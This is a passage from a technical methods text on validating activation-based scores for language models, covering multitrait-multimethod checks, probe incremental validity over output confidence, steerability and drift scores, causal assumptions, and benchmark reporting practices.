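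To see how bad the failure is, suppose each score is the sum of four independent parts: the property, the method, something common to all six measures (such as model size) and noise. Measures that share neither property nor method have a correlation of 0.20, which can come only from the common part, so that part accounts for 20 per cent of the variance. Sharing a property adds 0.15 to the correlation, and sharing a method adds 0.50. The variance in an activation score for capacity is then 50 per cent method, 20 per cent common part, 15 per cent noise and only 15 per cent capacity.

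Averaging the three activation scores makes this worse, because the noise and the three properties partly cancel while the method part is the same in all three scores. The method part makes up 62.5 per cent of the average's variance, and the three properties together make up about 6 per cent.

Campbell and Fiske thought that failing the third check was probably typical of research on individual differences. In 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. For activation scores, the "method" could include the network's width, the prompts or the choice of layer, since all three scores may use the same hidden states.

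### How many models the matrix needs

Correlations across a small set of models are very uncertain. The table gives 95 per cent intervals around the two main values in the invented matrix.

| Number of models | Interval around 0.35 | Interval around 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.05 to 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.08 to 0.57 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.16 to 0.51 | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| 250 | 0.24 to 0.45 | 0.63 to 0.76 |

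With 25 models, we cannot rule out zero agreement between methods. About 100 models are enough to show clearly that the method matters more than the property. To show that the property matters at all, we must distinguish a correlation of 0.35 from one of 0.20, and we need about 190 models for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, simulated how correlations settle as cases are added and concluded that samples should approach 250 in typical scenarios.

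Published matrices for language models can be much smaller. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares two personality questionnaires across 25 models. Models from the same family also resemble each other, so 25 related models provide less information than 25 independent ones. A researcher with only a few dozen models can still report the matrix with intervals, but passing or failing a check isn't conclusive with so few models.

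Collecting enough cases is easier when they are people or texts. *EviDial* (2026) reports judgements, made under five protocols, of whether nine symptoms of depression could be assessed for 560 identities. Judgements of the same symptom correlated at 0.738 across protocols, and judgements of different symptoms correlated at 0.309 within a protocol. Subtracting each participant's average changed these figures to 0.620 and −0.069, so most of the agreement between different symptoms came from participants' overall levels. *EviDial* warns that these correlations, though favourable, do not establish construct validity by themselves. Using prompts as cases would also provide enough cases to test an internal score, but only for claims about differences between prompts.

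### Method effects in tests of behaviour

Behavioural measures also have method effects. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning or bias. Benchmarks for different concepts often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same concept.

They then tested whether agreement between benchmarks depends on how they are scored. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they predicted each pair's correlation from whether the two benchmarks shared a concept and whether they shared a format (multiple choice, free answers matched to a reference, or free answers graded by a language model). The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they reduced format to two categories, graded by a language model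 or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for concept fell to −0.058.

The bias benchmark BBQ asks questions such as which of two people, a man and a woman, is strong when the text says only that both go to the gym. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with an average difference in correlation of 0.15 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23).

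Desai and colleagues did not remove general ability from these correlations, so general ability could explain why different abilities seemed inseparable. They also caution that a concept such as bias may cover several distinct things. If so, weak agreement between bias benchmarks doesn't make any of them a bad test. Their results suggest that three behavioural measures in the matrix of capacity, stability and control would share a method if they used the same grader, even if the tasks looked different.

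### A proposal to map output metrics

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod framework for evaluating language models. It treats each answer as a point in a space, for example with economic and social views as axes, and defines nine metrics, most of them distances or spreads in that space. Paraphrase instability, for instance, is the average distance between a model's answers to reworded versions of a question and the centre of those answers. The paper groups most of the metrics under three properties: instability, position and coverage of different viewpoints. The framework's methods are ways of asking a question, such as directly, in different words, in another language or with a persona.

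Sakhawat and colleagues show that these metrics can share one notation. Their larger claims remain proposals, because they ran no models and computed no correlation matrix. Their grid lists metric names where Campbell and Fiske's matrix has correlations. They describe the three properties as orthogonal, meaning unrelated, but give no data to support this.

Some of the metrics are also linked by their formulas. The score for divergence between languages is the average distance between a model's answers in different languages, divided by the model's paraphrase instability. If two models both have an average distance of 1.5, but their paraphrase instabilities are 1.5 and 0.5, their divergence scores are 1 and 3. The two metrics will therefore tend to correlate negatively across models even if rewording and translation have unrelated effects. Sakhawat and colleagues exclude arithmetic, formal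 logic and code from the framework, which covers only outputs. A researcher could borrow the idea of varying how models are asked, but would still have to measure every property by every method and compute the correlations.

### What a probe adds to output confidence

A score can pass all these checks and still be useless if a simpler measure already contains the same information. Incremental validity is how much a score predicts beyond what simpler measures already predict. For a language model, one simpler measure is output confidence, the probability the model gives to its most likely next token, which requires no extra computation.

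Researchers tested linear probes against this measure in 2026. For each token in a collection of Wikipedia text, they recorded the model's loss, its confidence and the norm (length) of a hidden-state vector. They fitted a linear regression of loss on confidence and norm, and labelled each token by whether its loss was above or below the regression's prediction. They then trained a probe to predict these labels from one layer's hidden states, and computed the rank correlation between the probe's output and the loss, with and without controlling for other measures.

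| Controls | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Norm | 0.514 | 0.646 | 0.212 |
| Confidence | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Confidence and norm | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Confidence, norm and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

Controlling for confidence and norm removed 44 per cent of the correlation on GPT-2. Across 14 models from six families, it removed 60.3 per cent on average, ranging from 43.8 to 75.8 per cent. Confidence accounted for nearly all of the reduction. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.01, so the fitting procedure doesn't explain the correlation that remained on GPT-2.

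How much new information the score appears to add depends heavily on which other measures it is compared with. Confidence uses only the highest probability, whereas entropy uses the whole distribution. Adding entropy to the comparison brings the reduction to 59 per cent on GPT-2 and 84 per cent on Qwen. On Qwen, a researcher who used only confidence and norm would report more than twice as much new information as one who also included entropy.

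Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, explain why an imperfect rival leaves something behind. Suppose a model's true uncertainty correlates 0.70 with both the probe's output and the loss, and nothing else connects them. The probe then correlates 0.49 with the loss. If measured confidence correlates 0.80 with true uncertainty, it correlates 0.56 with each of the other two, and the partial correlation is

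(0.49 − 0.56²) / (1 − 0.56²) = 0.26

Yet the probe contains no information beyond the uncertainty that confidence was supposed to capture. With a perfect measure of uncertainty in place of confidence, the result would be zero instead of 0.26. More data would only make the 0.26 look more certain. In Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations, the rate of false claims of incremental validity was highest with large samples and moderately reliable measures, and it sometimes approached 100 per cent.

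Controlling for confidence can also remove a real relationship between the internal signal and the error. The model computes its confidence from its hidden states, so confidence may be a step between the two. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that the same statistical test applies whether the control is a confounder, an intermediate step or a competing predictor. As with model size, a low partial correlation therefore shows only that the probe adds little information beyond confidence.

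### Differences between families at similar size

The probe researchers also ran a stricter test. They trained a small network to predict the errors from the model's last hidden state, which determines the output probabilities, and controlled for its predictions as well. The table shows what remained after this control.

| Model | After confidence and norm | After the last-layer predictor too |
|---|---|---|
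| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.263 | 0.144 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.255 | 0.137 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | −0.002 |

At 3 billion parameters, the remaining correlation is 2.9 times as high in Qwen as in Llama, and the two models' ranges did not overlap when the probes were retrained from different seeds. Size can't explain this, since the 1-billion-parameter Llama does better than the 3-billion one. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B even have the same number of layers, attention heads and hidden dimensions. Their training differed in too many ways to identify a cause.

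The researchers compared eight sizes of model in the Pythia family, all trained on the same data. The remaining correlation was about 0.105 in the two sizes with 24 layers and 16 heads, and between 0.21 and 0.38 in the other six. If the ranking were random, they calculated, this pair would have a 1 in 28 (0.036) chance of having the two lowest values. But two other sizes share a configuration of 32 layers and 32 heads, and the researchers could have made the same argument if those had scored lowest. Counting both pairs doubles the chance to 0.07. A third model with 24 layers and 16 heads, trained on deduplicated data, scored 0.100, which strengthens the case that the configuration matters. Still, nobody has varied the layers and heads separately.

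A score validated on one model family therefore still has to be tested on another. The null baseline can also differ between families. In Gemma 3 1B, a probe with random weights scored 0.213, compared with 0.388 for a trained probe.

### Does the remaining signal catch extra errors?

Despite the large drop, the researchers argue that a probe with a small remaining correlation can still be useful if it flags errors that confidence misses. They used confidence and the probe separately to flag the most suspicious 20 per cent of answers, then counted the errors that only the probe flagged. They did this for three chat models on reading comprehension, medical exam questions and a test of common misconceptions. In seven of the nine combinations of model and test, the errors that only the probe flagged made up between 10.9 and 13.4 per cent of all errors. In the other two, they made up 6.6 and 4.1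 per cent.

A random monitor would also catch extra errors, so these figures alone don't show that the monitor is useful. A random monitor that flags 20 per cent of answers catches, on average, 20 per cent of the errors that confidence missed. If confidence caught 35 per cent of all errors, the random monitor would catch 20 per cent of the remaining 65 per cent, or 13 per cent of the total. The researchers calculated this chance level for GPT-2's token predictions, counting a prediction as an error if its loss was above the median.

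| Share of tokens flagged | Caught only by the probe | Caught only by a random monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10.8 per cent of errors | 8.1 per cent of errors |
| 20 per cent | 14.9 per cent of errors | 13.0 per cent of errors |

The probe beats chance on GPT-2 by only 2.7 and 1.9 points. For the nine question-answering combinations, the researchers did not calculate a chance level, and they claim only that the two monitors catch different errors. Even the best result, 13.4 per cent, would beat chance only if confidence had caught more than a third of the errors.

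Using both monitors also means checking more answers. If each flags 20 per cent of answers and they overlap only by chance, together they flag 36 per cent. A fair comparison would flag 36 per cent using confidence alone, or limit the combined system to 20 per cent. The other monitor may still add useful signal, but the count of extra errors caught can't establish that.

### Choosing the rivals

A new score should have to beat the best prediction its user could make without it, from information that costs no more to obtain. The rivals therefore depend on the claim:

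| Claim about the score | Rivals to include |
|---|---|
| It flags wrong tokens | Highest probability, entropy, a predictor trained on the last layer |
| It flags wrong answers | Token count, average entropy per token, the model's stated confidence |
| It ranks models by ability | Parameter count, training compute, loss on new text |
| It predicts damage from quantisation | Loss before quantisation, weight decay, size of the weights |
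| It predicts whether steering will work | How cleanly the two groups of prompts separate |

The comparison should also include anything that enters the score's own formula, such as width or the number of tokens. The researcher should choose these measures before seeing the results and combine them in one predictor, because several weak measures can predict well together. That predictor should be able to fit curves and should get the same training data and as much tuning as the new score.

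The next step is to add the new score to this predictor and measure the improvement on prompts or models not used to fit either version. The improvement should be measured in units relevant to the decision, such as errors caught for a fixed number of checks. In Ogunade's experiment with African languages, for instance, someone deciding whether to compute the hidden-state scores can weigh a gain of 0.2 percentage points in accuracy against the extra computation. A partial correlation would not allow that comparison.

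## Testing whether the score predicts behaviour and whether interventions bear it out

A score can outperform every other score and still be of little use if it predicts the wrong outcome, so the choice of outcome needs as much checking as the score. Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, proposes a family of scores called Shesha to predict before release whether a model can be steered and to detect drift after release. The paper describes its methods and controls in enough detail for readers to examine both claims.

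### A label-based and a label-free score

Both scores start from embeddings, each of which represents a whole text as a single vector. Raju computes the cosine distance between every pair of texts in a sample.

For the label-based score, a second list contains 0 for each pair of texts with the same label, such as two positive film reviews, and 1 for each pair with different labels. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists. It is high when texts with the same label lie closer together than texts with different labels. It can't reach 1 because the second list has only two values. With many texts, the maximum is about 0.87 for two equally common labels and 0.82 for three.

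To compute the label-free score, which needs no second list, Raju splits the embedding's dimensions at random into two halves, computes all the distances between texts from each half, and takes the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. The score is the average over 30 splits. A high value means either half of the dimensions is enough to tell which texts are close together.

This score depends on the choice of coordinate axes. If one dimension carries most of the differences between texts, only one half of each split contains it, so the halves disagree. Rotating the embeddings can spread those differences over all the dimensions, which makes the halves agree without changing any distance between texts. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026), which introduced the score, notes this dependence.

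### How well the scores predicted steering

Raju tested 69 sentence-embedding models on artificial sentences with positive or negative sentiment, and also tested 35 of them on two standard datasets, SST-2 and MNLI. SST-2 contains positive and negative film reviews, and MNLI uses the same three-label task on pairs of sentences as Ogunade's test. Raju computed the scores on one set of texts and measured the steering results on a separate set, over 15 random seeds.

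Raju trained a linear probe to predict the labels and used its weight vector as the steering direction. For MNLI, which has three labels, the direction was the main axis of the probe's weights. Raju then added between −2 and 2 units of this direction to the test embeddings and recorded the largest fall in the probe's accuracy, counting a bigger fall as better steering.

| Correlation with the accuracy drop | Artificial sentences | SST-2 | MNLI |
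|---|---|---|---|
| Label-based score | 0.894 | 0.962 | 0.974 |
| Label-based score, controlling for class separation | 0.665 | 0.764 | 0.620 |
| Label-free score | 0.767 | 0.103 | 0.221 |
| Fisher discriminant | 0.888 | 0.885 | 0.952 |
| Procrustes alignment | 0.797 | 0.976 | 0.886 |

The second row controls for the Fisher discriminant and the silhouette score, two standard measures of how cleanly classes separate. Raju concludes from it that the label-based score captures something beyond separation. The label-free score barely works on real text. For MNLI, the main text reports a non-significant correlation of 0.35, but a lower correlation of 0.343 was significant for another measure in the same analysis, so the appendix's figure of 0.221 is probably the right one.

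Two null baselines support the label-based score. Shuffling the labels reduced it to −0.001 on all three tasks, and the probe's direction caused larger accuracy drops than random directions did. This advantage shrank as the tasks got harder. The drops were 10.8 times as large as those from random directions on the artificial sentences, 2.7 times on SST-2 and 1.3 times on MNLI, where the label-based score averaged only 0.02. The correlation of 0.974 is therefore with models' success at a kind of steering that barely beat random directions.

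### What the accuracy drop measures

Psychologists call a criterion contaminated when it partly reflects something other than the outcome it is meant to measure. The probe's initial accuracy probably contaminates the accuracy drop.

A linear probe for two classes puts a flat boundary through the space of embeddings and labels each text by the side its embedding falls on. The probe's weight vector is perpendicular to this boundary. Adding α units of this vector moves every embedding towards the same side, so the probe changes a text's label only if its embedding starts on the other side, less than α units from the boundary.

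For example, take five negative texts at −0.8, −0.6, −0.5, −0.3 and −0.2 from the boundary, and five positive ones at −0.15, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The probe gets nine out of ten right. After a shift of 0.4 it gets eight right, because two negative texts have crossed over and the misclassified positive one has too. After a shift of 1 it labels everything positive and gets five right. Larger shifts change nothing more. Once the shift exceeds every text's distance from the boundary,

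accuracy drop = baseline accuracy − chance

In the example, that is 90 − 50 = 40 percentage points. "Steering success" would then rank models by the accuracy of an ordinary probe, and a score based on how well labels match distances would naturally predict that ranking.

Whether this applies to Raju's results depends on the length of the embeddings. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart. If every embedding has length 1 and the probe assigns some texts to each class, no text can be further than 2 from the boundary, so the largest shift always reaches the limit. Raju scaled embeddings to length 1 in the drift experiments but does not state their length in the steering experiments.

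If the lengths varied between models, the criterion would have a different fault. Multiplying all the embeddings in the example by 20 and moving the boundary to match would still leave the probe with nine out of ten right. But the nearest correctly classified text would now be 4 units from the boundary, so a shift of 2 would flip nothing and the drop would be zero. One set of embeddings would look very steerable and the other impossible to steer, even though both contain the same information.

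The random-direction control moves each text 2 units along a random direction. In 768 dimensions, a common width for these models, such a direction has an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.03 with the probe's direction, so the text moves only about 0.06 units towards or away from the boundary. On SST-2, these small movements produced more than a third of the full accuracy drop, so a shift about 35 times as large, along the probe's own direction, has very likely reached the limit. This argument does not depend on the length of the embeddings.

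Some evidence weighs against this interpretation. Raju reports that models specialised for search often classify well but are among the least steerable, which could not happen if every drop equalled baseline accuracy minus chance. But the paper gives no accuracies for those models, and longer embeddings could produce the same pattern. Plotting each model's drop against its baseline accuracy would settle the question.

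The partial correlations don't settle whether the score itself predicts behaviour, because they don't control for baseline accuracy. Class separation is an imperfect stand-in for it, so baseline accuracy could still explain the remaining correlation, which is the problem Westfall and Yarkoni described. Raju's procedure had already computed baseline accuracy for every model and seed, so adding it to the controls would take almost no extra work.

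A more basic problem is that no model generated any text. These models output an embedding, and only the probe processes it after the shift. The experiment therefore shows how a classifier responds when its inputs move in the direction of its own weights. Raju acknowledges that steering during text generation remains untested.

### Criteria taken from what models produce

Several studies from 2026 steer a language model partway through its computation and measure its output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) shows that the two kinds of criterion can give very different results. In Gemma-2-2B, a trained probe was more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer, but steering at early layers did not change the probability of the target word. Those layers could still look highly steerable by the accuracy-drop criterion, because a probe that accurate has a lot of accuracy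 to lose.

Billa's own predictor applies the model's output matrix to the hidden states of an intermediate layer and measures how often the correct next word ranks first. Across 24 pairs of concepts, the predictor's highest value over all layers had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. Part of this correlation comes from concepts where both values are near zero. Without them, it was 0.50 to 0.52 on two of the smaller models and 0.84 to 0.93 on three others. The steering effect is also limited by a word's starting probability. The word "she" already had a probability of about 0.4 before steering, which left less room for an increase.

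Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested whether class separation itself predicts how well steering works, using six models and 38 multiple-choice datasets. They measured separation as the squared distance between the two group averages divided by the spread within the groups, and steering success as how steeply the model's preference for the intended answer rose with steering strength. The correlation between the two was 0.76. After they controlled for dataset, it was 0.74, or 0.56 by rank. They stress that these are correlations, and that a vector might steer answers well while making free text less fluent.

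Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, examined free text directly. Their score, d′, is the gap between two groups of training examples along the steering direction, divided by their typical spread:

d′ = |mean₁ − mean₂| / √(½ (variance₁ + variance₂))

Hundia and colleagues used the score to choose a layer for steering five behaviours, such as sycophancy, in three models. A language model then judged how strongly each response showed the behaviour. The researchers kept a steering strength only if at least 29 of 32 responses were reasonably fluent, because a judge can mistake gibberish for a behaviour such as hallucination.

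| Task and source of the steering vector | Share of best possible gain, top layer by d′ | Best of top three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over response tokens | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last response token | 33% | 90% |

These are medians over combinations of model and behaviour, so some failures don't show. For hallucination in Llama, the vector from the last token before the response reached a behaviour score of only 0.44 at the layer ranked first by d′, compared with 0.97 at the best layer. The last column also needs a baseline, since the best of three randomly chosen layers would recover some of the gain by chance.

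The same geometry was much less useful for judging single responses than for choosing a layer. Hundia and colleagues compared which side of the midpoint each steered response fell on with whether the response showed the behaviour. In multiple choice, agreement was nearly perfect for three behaviours (0.92 to 1.00 on a scale where 0 is chance) and close to chance for the other two. In free text, agreement varied widely between behaviours and models.

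Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, producing 1.4 million steered responses covering 150 concepts. A language model labelled each response as under-steered, successful or over-steered (no longer a coherent answer to the prompt). Its labels agreed well with human ones (kappa 0.83). The success rate rose and then fell as the steering got stronger, and averaged only 11 to 23 per cent across models and methods. A criterion like Raju's, which takes the largest effect over all strengths, can't separate success from over-steering.

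Fan and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the label from hidden states during the first few generated tokens. Its macro-F1 was about 0.80 for concepts in its training data and 0.72 for new ones. The second figure is the relevant one for someone who wants to steer a new concept.

### Does the score give early warning of drift?

Raju uses a different formula for drift. The score is 1 minus the rank correlation between a model's pairwise distances before and after some change, using all the dimensions. Shesha's code also lists the drift measures separately from the split-half score. Raju describes label-free stability as failing for steering and succeeding for drift, but the two results come from different calculations.

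Like CKA, the drift score ignores rotations, because a rotation leaves every cosine distance unchanged. This undermines one of Raju's explanations, that the drift score is more sensitive than CKA because CKA ignores rotations.

The drift experiments do use a relevant criterion, lost accuracy on a task. Raju added increasing amounts of random noise to the embeddings of 26 models and measured how well a classifier still worked. Three measures predicted the loss almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.927 for Shesha, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes. As in Loftus's experiment with wrong labels, only the noise level varied within each model, so high correlations are easy to get. The noise level itself might predict the loss just as well, but Raju doesn't report its correlation.

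Raju instead argues for Shesha on the grounds that it detects change at lower noise levels. With the detection threshold set at 5 per cent for every measure, Shesha crossed it at a lower noise level than CKA in 19 of the 26 models and at the same level in the other seven. But the measures use different scales, so a 5 per cent reading does not represent the same amount of change on each. At a noise level of 0.10, the average reading was 5.4 per cent for Shesha and 3.9 per cent for CKA. Lowering CKA's threshold to 3.9 per cent would have removed most of Shesha's advantage. The claim that Shesha detects twice as much change after instruction tuning (25.1 against 12.9 per cent) also relies on comparing percentages across different scales.

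Procrustes raised the alarm earliest, at an average noise level of 0.04, but Raju counts this against it because it also raised more false alarms. The main text gives false-alarm rates of 44 per cent for Procrustes and 7.3 per cent for both Shesha and CKA. A figure caption gives 38.7 per cent for Procrustes and 6.5 per cent for Shesha, which would be 48 and 8 of the 124 cases it mentions. In both versions, Procrustes's rate is about six times Shesha's, and neither version shows a lower rate for Shesha than for CKA.

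Early warnings and false alarms are also hard to tell apart in these experiments. Raju calls an alarm false if accuracy has fallen by less than 1 per cent. Shesha's average reading crosses the threshold at a noise level of 0.10, when accuracy has fallen by 0.4 per cent. In the noise experiment, Raju treats an alarm at that point as an early warning because adding more noise always led to damage. A developer who sees the same reading after an update doesn't know whether damage will follow.

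A fairer comparison varies the threshold and computes the AUROC. Raju did this for small changes to model weights and obtained 0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, Shesha detected 90.2 per cent of the harmful changes and Procrustes 85.4 per cent. This suggests that all three measures detect this kind of damage about equally well, and that Shesha may have a small advantage over Procrustes at strict thresholds.

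The 5 per cent threshold would be impractical for ordinary updates. Raju measured drift in 23 pairs of models, nearly all of them a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The smallest drift was 10.3 per cent, so every pair would have set off the alarm, even though developers tune models to make them more useful. It is also unclear whether compression would set off the alarm, because the main text gives the drift from storing weights in 4 bits as 3.6 per cent and the appendix gives it as 6.2 per cent.

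### What an intervention can establish

Raju writes that "stability is what ensures control". Joshi and colleagues sort such claims by the evidence they require, using three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

| Level | Question for a stability score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do models with higher scores steer better? | Scores and steering results for many models |
| Intervention | Does raising stability improve steering on average? | Models altered to be more stable, compared with unaltered ones |
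| Counterfactual | Would this failed attempt have worked if the model had been more stable? | An intervention plus a model of what stays fixed |

Raju's correlations belong to the first level. The intervention in the experiments moves the embeddings but does not manipulate stability. The more steerable models in the study were also trained differently, which could have caused both their higher scores and their larger accuracy drops.

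A researcher could test whether the label-free score's value is what makes steering work by rotating the model's hidden states. In many language models, adjusting the surrounding weights can compensate for the rotation, so that every output stays the same. If the researcher also rotates the steering vector, steering works exactly as before, but the label-free score can change a great deal. If it does, the score's value can't be what makes steering work, although it might still correlate with steering because of how training usually arranges the dimensions.

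Successful steering is also limited evidence. Joshi and colleagues use the term control handle for a vector that reliably shifts a model towards refusal. Such a vector changes the output under the tested conditions, but this doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction to decide whether to refuse, since the vector may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut. The direction may also not be unique. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors, found two sets of directions that classified failures about equally well, at 51.2 and 51.5 per cent. Their cosine similarities were only 0.23 to 0.54, so classification accuracy could not show which set to intervene on.

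A failed intervention is informative when the researcher can rule out weak steering as the cause. *Representation Without Control* (2026) read a property from a Gemma model's hidden states with a linear method, but steering along the corresponding direction failed. Reversing the vector also failed to push the output the other way, which it should have done if the vector had merely been too weak.

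### Stating the assumptions

An intervention supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions, and Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers rarely state them. Activation patching, for example, copies activations from one run of a model into another. To conclude that the patched part normally produces the behaviour, a researcher has to assume that patching did not switch on another, usually inactive pathway. A large change in the output doesn't test that assumption, because it could have come through the other pathway.

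Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found none with a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a good result on some validation measure as causal support. Two people coded a further 30 papers and judged that between 19 and 26 did the same, depending on how disagreements were resolved. Lin and Liu also report that none of the 30 had a dedicated section on assumptions, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would seldom show whether a paper has one. The ten-paper audit is better evidence on that point, though only one person did the coding and the papers were not a random sample.

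They propose that papers state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and how the evidence supports it, then list the assumptions in the main text. For each assumption, researchers would report a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it were false. Raju, for example, would list the assumption that a probe's accuracy is a proxy for a model's behaviour, and could test it by steering a model that generates text.

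### Predict, intervene, validate

Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* combines prediction and intervention in one procedure. The researcher first registers a prediction and its threshold, then tests it on models created afterwards. Next, the researcher intervenes on the proposed mechanism, using controls and several doses. Finally, the researcher tests whether the claim still holds under new conditions, without adjusting any settings.

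Bugaud tried this on small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state forward. The claim was about dimensions of that state that do not respond to the input. On 300 newly trained networks, the registered prediction had an AUROC of 0.97. At the chosen threshold, 97.8 per cent of the networks it flagged were true cases, and it found 92.0 per cent of all true cases. Editing the proposed mechanism's weights broke the mechanism in all 393 trials. The claim also held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

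Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds, which is a good sign that the procedure can reject a wrong one. Its main limitation for language models is the compute needed to train many of them. Training 300 small recurrent networks takes little compute, but a researcher studying large language models usually has to work with a few dozen existing ones.

### A test for a steering score

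Suppose a researcher wants to claim that models scoring above some threshold can be steered towards a more formal style. The researcher first develops the score on one set of model families, then freezes everything, including the formula, the layer rule, the prompts and the threshold. Next, the researcher computes the score for models from other families and publishes the predictions before steering any of those models.

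The criterion should come from generated text. For each model, the researcher could choose the steering strength on one set of prompts, then use new prompts to measure the share of responses that are formal, fluent and still answer the question. Subtracting the share measured without steering prevents naturally formal models from counting as steerable. The researcher also has to fix in advance the minimum gain that counts as success, say 30 percentage points, and the range of steering strengths. The range matters because results can depend on which interventions the researcher samples, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) found in tests on an image network and GPT-2 Small. Steering vectors should have the same length relative to each model's activations, and random vectors of that length provide the null baseline.

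With 20 held-out models, half of them steerable, a score no better than guessing has a 2 per cent chance of classifying 15 or more correctly, so 15 is a reasonable pass mark. A score that is right for 80 per cent of models would pass about 80 per cent of the time, but one right for 70 per cent would pass only 42 per cent. These figures assume the models are independent, so they don't hold if several come from the same family.

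The score also has to predict behaviour better than baseline probe accuracy and d′, which take about as much computation. Only the models on which the predictions disagree can show whether it does. If there are four of them, a score no better than its rival would still do better on all four by chance one time in 16. A small set of held-out models can therefore show that a score predicts behaviour without showing that it improves on those two measures.

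The researcher would also need an intervention to claim that stability itself helps steering. They could fine-tune copies of the same model so that some become more stable while class separation and baseline probe accuracy stay the same, then compare how well steering works on each. Fine-tuning at several strengths would show whether steering improves as stability rises.

A drift score needs a similar test that uses real updates instead of added noise. The researcher would use one group of updates to set each measure's threshold so that all the measures have the same false-alarm rate, then compare the measures on later updates. Both groups should include successful instruction tuning and harmless compression as well as updates that damaged the model, because a useful alarm has to distinguish the damaging updates from the others.

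## Reporting the evidence and deciding what the score may be used for

Suppose a developer fine-tunes one 8-billion-parameter model for many customers, and some versions lose accuracy. Fully evaluating every version would be expensive, so the developer wants to use a drift score to choose which ones to evaluate. To test this plan, the developer fully evaluates 200 new versions, regardless of their scores, and the results fit on one page.

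### A record for an invented drift score

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A version scoring above 0.20 is more likely to be damaged, so it should get a full evaluation before release |
| Formula | 1 minus the rank correlation between the pairwise distances among 500 prompts before and after fine-tuning |
| Choices | Layer 16, last token, cosine distance. Layer and threshold set on 60 earlier versions. AUROC is 0.79 to 0.87 at layers 12 to 20 |
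| Reliability | 0.93, estimated from random halves of the prompts |
| Null baseline | At most 0.09 in 20 runs of further training on the original data |
| Confounds | Same prompts every time, so text length and sample size are fixed. AUROC is 0.86 overall and 0.81 among versions with similar numbers of training steps. Model size not tested |
| Rivals | With 62 evaluations, the size of the weight change and loss on new text together find 22 damaged versions. Adding the drift score raises this to 31 (95 per cent interval for the gain: 3 to 15) |
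| Criterion | A loss of at least 2 points in average accuracy on ten tasks |
| Result | The score flagged 30 of 40 damaged versions and 32 of 160 undamaged ones |
| Intervention | Not tested |
| Coverage | One model, one training recipe, English prompts |

The strongest claim this evidence supports is: "In 200 new versions of this model, a drift score above 0.20 flagged 75 per cent of the damaged versions (95 per cent interval 60 to 86) and 20 per cent of the undamaged ones (15 to 27), and it helped find damage that two simpler measures missed."

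The sentence leaves out stability because the developer never compared the score with another measure of stability. It also includes no claim that limiting drift would prevent damage, or that 0.20 is the right threshold for another model. The developer should write "not tested" in the record where that is true, because readers may take a missing line to mean there was no problem.

### What 445 benchmark papers left out

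Many language model tests are published without all the information that such a record would need. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers from six leading conferences that introduced benchmarks.

| What the papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined the property they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Used a widely agreed definition, among papers that gave one | 52.2% |
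| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar properties | 35.2% |

The first two rows together imply that about 41 per cent of the papers gave a widely agreed definition. Bean and colleagues also found that 12.3 per cent chose test questions only from easily available data, and another 27.0 per cent did so in part. Most papers had one main reviewer. For the 46 papers with two reviewers, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement, so the figures that depend most on judgement are approximate.

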